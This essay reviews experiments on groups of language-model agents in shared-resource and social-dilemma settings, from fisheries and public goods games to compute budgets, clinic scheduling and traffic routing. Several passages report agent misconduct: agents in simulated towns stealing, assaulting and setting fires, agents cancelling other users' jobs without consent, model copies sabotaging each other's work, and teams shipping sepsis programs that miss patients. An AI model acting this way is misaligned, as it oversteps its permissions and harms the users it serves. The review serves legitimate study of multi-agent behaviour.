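In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws as short programs, preview their effects and vote on them. Approved laws ran automatically in later rounds. An agent left the game permanently if its catch and savings couldn't cover the seven fish it needed each round. Eight models played five runs each in every condition, so each percentage below is based on 40 runs.

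| Fishery | Nobody starves, without laws | Nobody starves, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under plenty is uncertain, because its p-value of 0.035 rises to 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons. The poorest fishery isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense, because even perfect restraint can't feed five agents. The group would need outside supplies or fewer members.

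The agents proposed laws that removed members, but almost never passed them if the preview named who would be removed. Rehm took one such law from a run and put slightly different versions to the vote. The law passed 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In another test, with a different law and too few fish for everyone, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% after one about self-interest. Measuring a model's "willingness to sacrifice" with one wording would therefore have been of little use in predicting its votes under the other.

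### Does more reasoning help?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggests that extended reasoning can hurt results in public goods games where players can pay to punish free-riders. By Borah's account, models built to reason at length avoided paying for punishment and free-rode more than other models, which lowered their own payoffs as well as the group's.

In other tests, more reasoning improved some outcomes and had no clear effect on others. In the poorest of Rehm's fisheries, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, though all eleven successful runs involved removing members. In the energy experiment, more reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall at the lowest refilling rate from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

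The type of game may explain part of this. In a simple public good game, a player who thinks harder finds that free-riding earns it more, but in a fishery or an energy reserve, the same player may find that overuse will hurt it later. More reasoning would then make a model better at following its incentives, whether they favor free-riding or restraint. None of these studies tested that explanation, and it doesn't account for the GPT and Grok results. A direct test would have the same models play one game of each type at several levels of reasoning effort.

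### From four agents to hundreds

Calling a language model for every move is too expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had each model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program. The prompts asked for either selfish or collective behaviour, with four synonyms for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games of 20 rounds:

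- **Public good.** Each contribution doubles, and everyone shares the result equally.
- **Collective risk.** Everybody gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- **Common pool.** Players harvest a regrowing stock either moderately or intensively.

Groups had up to 256 members, and testing only groups of four would have missed the worst failure. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of selfish and collective strategies, but even purely collective groups of 64 reached only half of the possible range of total reward.

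A strategy's average cooperation rate was also a poor guide to how well groups held up. The team ran every program against all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with four players and measured how often it cooperated. Gemini's collective strategies cooperated less than the other models' did, yet Gemini's groups held up best in the public good game. One reason is that Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated much more than the other models' selfish strategies in every round except the last. This difference doesn't show in the average because three-quarters of the possible histories belong to the last round.

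Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users for 2,000 generations, in which users tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. Total reward is on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best.

| Game | Total reward, groups of 4 | Total reward, groups of 64 | Users with collective prompts, groups of 4 | Users with collective prompts, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
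| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Larger groups should cooperate less, because a contributor in the public good game gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Chance also helps small groups. If 40% of users choose collective prompts, about one in 39 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and other users will imitate them because of their high rewards. In groups of 64 this practically never happens.

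Cooperative strategies became rare in this simulation because users dropped them; the models didn't learn. A model's behavior could therefore disappear from use even if its developer never changed it. The strategies were also anonymous and couldn't communicate, which removes much of what helps people cooperate in large groups.

### The simulated towns

In 2026, several news outlets reported that AI models had founded towns and that some of the towns had descended into crime. The stories were based on *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in each of five towns for 15 days. They could talk, work, vote, steal, punch and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. All towns had the same rules against violence and theft. In four towns, all the agents ran on the same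 model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town had a mix of the four models.

The crime counts below come from the company's statement, as quoted by IFLScience. Only Claude's count of zero also appears in the original report.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

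Crime and survival were separate outcomes in the models' towns. Grok's and Gemini's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day, but all of Grok's were dead within four days, while all of Gemini's survived. GPT-5-mini's agents were almost entirely peaceful and died because they neglected to keep themselves alive. Fortune (2026) contrasted the deaths in Grok's town with the absence of crime in Claude's, but a headline about either outcome alone gives a poor picture of a town.

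Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed a few violent ones in the mixed town, which is the result most relevant to prediction. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, which fits the earlier experiments on partners. The rules were also weaker than they looked. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that agents could report a crime, but that a report had no effect and nobody was ever punished.

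The towns are weak evidence about social dilemmas in particular, because nobody checked whether the payoffs formed one, the agents had more than 120 tools, and the simulation used live news and weather. The published figures come from one run per town. The company ran each set-up several times and found the same broad pattern, although the numbers varied.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at a 2024 conference that tested agents with unfamiliar partners more carefully. The contest placed each entry once in the majority and once in the minority, among partners its designers hadn't seen. Entrants could change only the program around the language model, so nobody could win by using a better model. Some entries negotiated reasonably well, but they struggled to persuade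 others or enforce a norm.

### What the models' earlier habits predicted

For models trained inside a game, the payoffs predicted later behavior well, but early cooperation did not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began by cooperating and ended up in mutual defection, as equilibrium analysis of a ten-round game predicts.

The way reward training is done probably affects how completely it erases such habits. Piche and colleagues list only a tiny penalty for drifting from the original model in the two splitting games, and none in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A stronger penalty might have preserved more cooperation. They also measured behaviour only inside the games, so we can't tell from their results whether the greedy models became less honest or less careful elsewhere.

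Copies of the same prompted model often behaved alike across runs, so a model's habits help somewhat in predicting its behavior. However, they don't indicate how cooperative it is in general. GPT-5.4 Mini drained the energy reserve less than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did, but in the public good game its selfish strategies earned close to the worst possible total, while Gemini's did well.

The effect of safety training is harder to judge because none of these experiments compared the same model before and after it. The developers of all four models in the towns had trained them to avoid harm, yet the outcomes ranged from no crimes to 683. Knowing that a model has had safety training is therefore not enough to predict how a group of copies will behave. Testing whether safety training helps would require running the same group twice, once with the finished model and once with a version from before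 that training. The earlier version would need enough training in following instructions to play the game, or the comparison would measure competence instead.

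## Comparing one agent for all users with one agent for each

The energy-reserve experiment couldn't distinguish the effects of poor planning from those of divided control. A direct test holds the model and the tasks fixed and changes only whether one agent serves everyone or each user has their own. This applies the solo baseline from earlier sections to AI assistants.

Unlike the agents that learned to overharvest the orchard, the agents in this section were not trained in their test environments, so their failures can't be habits learned from the game's rewards.

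### Four shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent for all users with one agent for each in 77 scenarios, using up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. It measures whether users' work gets done, whereas GovSim and similar tests measure payoffs in a game.

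| Environment | What the users share | Scenarios | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | One night's supply of tokens, the units of text a model produces | 25 | Value of the finished jobs |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | 3 | Value of the fixes released |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 24 | Urgent patients seen in time, and the patients they displace rebooked |
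| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | 25 | Whether the result respects one user's special request |

(All but the merge queue make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.)

In the first condition, a coordinator receives every user's request. In the team conditions, each user has a separate agent. These agents can message one another in a communicating team but not in a silent one.

A coordinator tries to satisfy all the users and starts with all their requests, while each team agent serves one user and starts with that user's request. A difference in results between the two conditions could therefore come from divided control, conflicting goals or missing information.

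### The compute budget

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs are for a launch review on Monday, and Viktor's are for a paper. Omar's are routine, and his agent may drop as many as necessary. Rosa's can wait until Friday.

All the jobs start automatically. At their planned rates they together use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours, but the jobs need 15. If no agent steps in, most of the work stops about a third of the way through, and only finished jobs count. Running all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's to completion would take 99 million tokens. Two of the four users have already offered to give way, so the agents mainly need to find this out and stop the right jobs early.

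The table gives the average share of the best possible value across scenarios.

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Communicating team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

With Opus 5, the coordinator beat the communicating team in all 22 scenarios with usable results. Results for the other models were less consistent, and Qwen3.8-max teams won in 7 of 25 scenarios.

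In larger teams, a smaller share of agents took any action during a run. The share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents changed less, falling from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rising from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. A few active agents could in principle manage the whole budget, so low participation alone doesn't explain the poor results. Paliskara and colleagues also link them to late starts and especially to tokens used on jobs that never finished.

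Any agent could cancel any job, including another user's. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other agents' jobs without agreement or notice between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another language model judged whether the owner had agreed, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. Runs with these cancellations usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. As with tagging in the orchard, harming one agent could help the group by reducing the load on the resource.

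Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads helped even when they could only give advice. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

This suggests that teams lacked an agent responsible for setting priorities, but the comparison has some flaws. Every lead had instructions to put the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator's instructions were only to do its best for everyone. The users also told their own agents to follow the lead, which may have reduced conflict between them. Technical errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs in most versions of the test.

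### Code, patients and dinner

In the merge queue, four users each want a bug fix in the next release, but the test machines can't process all four in time. With Opus 5, communicating teams released 81% of the best possible value and coordinators released 92%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%.

Adding a lead did not fix this on its own. In the hardest scenario, a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority, with no lead, raised the score to 97%. Sonnet 5 teams reached only 67% that way, but 95% when the agents were also told that the lowest-ranked fix was excluded. These tests, with about five runs per scenario, suggest that the teams needed an agreed ranking more than a lead.

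In the clinic, urgent patients call during the morning and agents must move routine appointments to fit them in. Each caller has an agent, so teams have 17 to 52 members. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived in separate calls, communicating teams trailed the coordinator by 8 to 36 percentage points. When one call contained all the facts, the gap fell below 5 points for three models but stayed at about 12 for Opus 5 and 10 for Qwen3.8-max. The researchers chose scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well, which may have widened these gaps.

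Messages often didn't help. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of patients without messages and 69.5% when they could send them. Only GPT-5.6-terra teams did better with messages, by about 3 points. Agents that couldn't send messages could still leave notes on patients' records, which may have been all the communication they needed. Sending a message also ended an agent's turn, so some agents may have sent messages when they should have been booking.

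The most successful instructions told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a visit that day, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams, compared with 84.3% for Opus 5 coordinators, and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, compared with 74.2% for Sonnet 5 coordinators. The coordinators didn't get these instructions, so the results show that teams can do the task, but not that they are better at it than coordinators.

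The personal assistants place a group order or make a booking. In one scenario, a colleague with coeliac disease asks the others not to spend the shared dinner budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him, because two cheap sides are enough. Opus 5 coordinators respected such requests in 88% of runs, and communicating teams in 44%. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 75% and 37%. Silent teams rarely did so.

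The main problem seems to have been timing rather than greed, which is a poor explanation when the request is to take less. In 94 to 99% of the runs in which a team placed an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the request. But the message had reached the model's working text in only 47 to 67%, because agents could check out before new messages arrived.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes. Opus 5 succeeded in 45.5% of reruns with no changes, and letting only a lead check out made almost no difference (47.4%). Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%.

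### Does the coordinator simply know more?

One could object that the comparison measures information rather than coordination, because a coordinator sees every user's request. Information certainly matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discuss a choice and vote, with the decisive facts divided among them. For most models, the groups chose correctly 17 to 36% of the time, while groups of the strongest model did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

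In the clinic, missing information explains much of the gap for some models but not for Opus 5. For 80% of the patients Opus 5 teams failed in the scattered condition, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run, compared with 47% for Sonnet 5.

The compute budget provides better evidence against the objection. A team lead started without the users' requests and had to gather the details from the other agents and a shared dashboard, so it began with less information than the coordinator. Yet teams whose lead was told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator at two of the three sizes. The lead's better instructions may explain some of this. A cleaner test would give every team agent all the users' requests at the start and change nothing else. If that closed the gap, the objection would be right.

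Giving the personal assistants house rules against changing another user's items without permission wasn't enough either. With the rules, Opus 5 teams respected the special request more often (58% of runs instead of 44%), but in 73% of runs some agent still made a change that went against it.

### Nobody checks the whole

The users in these experiments want different things, so it is hard to separate conflict from a lack of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) removed the conflict by giving all the agents one shared task. It compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

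The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because on the test data, treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

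Teams wrote programs that caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For two less capable models, the difference was 5 points or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which people may fail to help when others could help instead. Psychologists have studied this effect in bystanders to emergencies. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points, which shrank to 4 after the analysis accounted for the three behaviours.

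That is an association, and it was weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, 3 points, although it had the largest on the sepsis task. So neither a model's performance alone nor its gap on another task reliably predicts what a team will do.

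The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Reviews and a group chat didn't reliably help. The programmers were also neglectful partly because they were obeying the manager, who had assigned each of them one module.

### A recovered server that is too popular

Groups can also fail when every agent reacts sensibly to correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down.

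To compare groups fairly, the researchers scripted the opening rounds, so that nine agents always had an unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could now process six jobs and server B two. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of completed jobs is

$$C(m,b) = \min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. If all nine choose A, they complete six and B stands idle.

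The agents saw a record of a successful request at A, so they had good evidence that A was working. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol then sent all or nearly all their requests there and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents sent too many requests to B and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

Nine agents that each chose A independently with a probability of 74% would complete 7.40 jobs on average. Choosing A when the other eight agents do is also a poor choice for the individual, because the ninth agent has a 6 in 9 chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B. Telling Haiku and Luna agents how many competitors remained didn't solve the problem, and Haiku agents still chose A every time.

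What helped was giving the agents something to differ about. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each prompt without explaining it.

| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Each model chose A about as often when its agents shared a number as when they had different numbers, so the improvement came from spreading the choices within each group. Haiku agents didn't respond to the numbers at all, and Luna agents hardly did. The waste also depended on the deadline. For Haiku and Luna, it disappeared when the agents had a second chance to submit or when only six jobs remained.

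### The emptier road

The same team found a more persistent failure in a traffic game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini choose between two identical roads each day. If $n$ of $N$ drivers choose a road, the trip takes

$$20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N} \text{ minutes}$$

When drivers split evenly between the two roads, every trip takes 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers might see the message and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. This pattern persisted in all ten groups after 100 days.

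With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes and would need 26.4 after switching alone. The agents rarely switched, and they often mentioned other drivers switching when they explained why. The other road never became crowded, because all the agents stayed off it to avoid the crowd they expected there.

The warning also added time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 3 to 5 minutes, and neither model got stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering cut its average under the warning to 70 to 75 minutes. Reasoning doesn't always help, though, since GPT-6 Luna got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

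Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent saw only the previous day's travel times, 65 minutes when five received the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did.

Given the same warning, groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the roads and averaged 62 minutes. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others avoided it. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80.

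### Which of these failures are social dilemmas?

The theory of social dilemmas best fits cases where agents have conflicting goals. Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory tasks on the same piece of software, and the copies began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic didn't measure the payoffs, but they are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma if each copy prefers a truce to an endless fight but would gain by attacking a copy that has stood down. The compute budget resembles a common-pool resource in the scenarios where users compete, because an agent that stops its own user's jobs leaves more for the others.

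Whether the theory covers a lack of responsibility depends on whether an agent gains by leaving the work to others. If checking the whole system burdens one agent and benefits everyone, the check is a public good and the others are tempted to free-ride. But the sepsis programmers had a common goal, so none gained by leaving the check to someone else. In the terms of the section on reward exchange, they already shared all their rewards, so stronger incentives to share could not have helped.

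The servers and the roads don't fit the theory of social dilemmas, in which the selfish choice harms the group, because here the selfish choice would have helped it. A driver who left the crowded road would have saved 69 minutes and lowered the group's average by almost 3 minutes. An agent that moved from server A to server B would have improved its own chances and raised the total from six jobs to seven. Neither group was in equilibrium, so equilibrium analysis would have predicted a better result than the researchers saw.

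Copies of one model with the same information tend to make the same choice, even when they need to make different ones. The identical Q-learners that could never take turns had the same problem. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinator can avoid it by assigning the jobs itself, but they haven't tested one.

Several causes can also operate at once. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Each agent may have gained by sending requests more often than the others, which is an ordinary social dilemma, but the agents also chose the same bad strategy because they were alike.

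An experimenter can separate the causes of a group's failure by changing one thing at a time. If the group still fails when all the agents have the same goal, conflict isn't the whole explanation. If it recovers when one agent is made responsible for the result, with no new information or advice, the agents were probably leaving the work to one another. If giving the agents different inputs is enough to fix the failure, they were too similar. For the road game, Ezaki and colleagues propose mixing several models in one group, which would test whether a more varied population avoids the trap.
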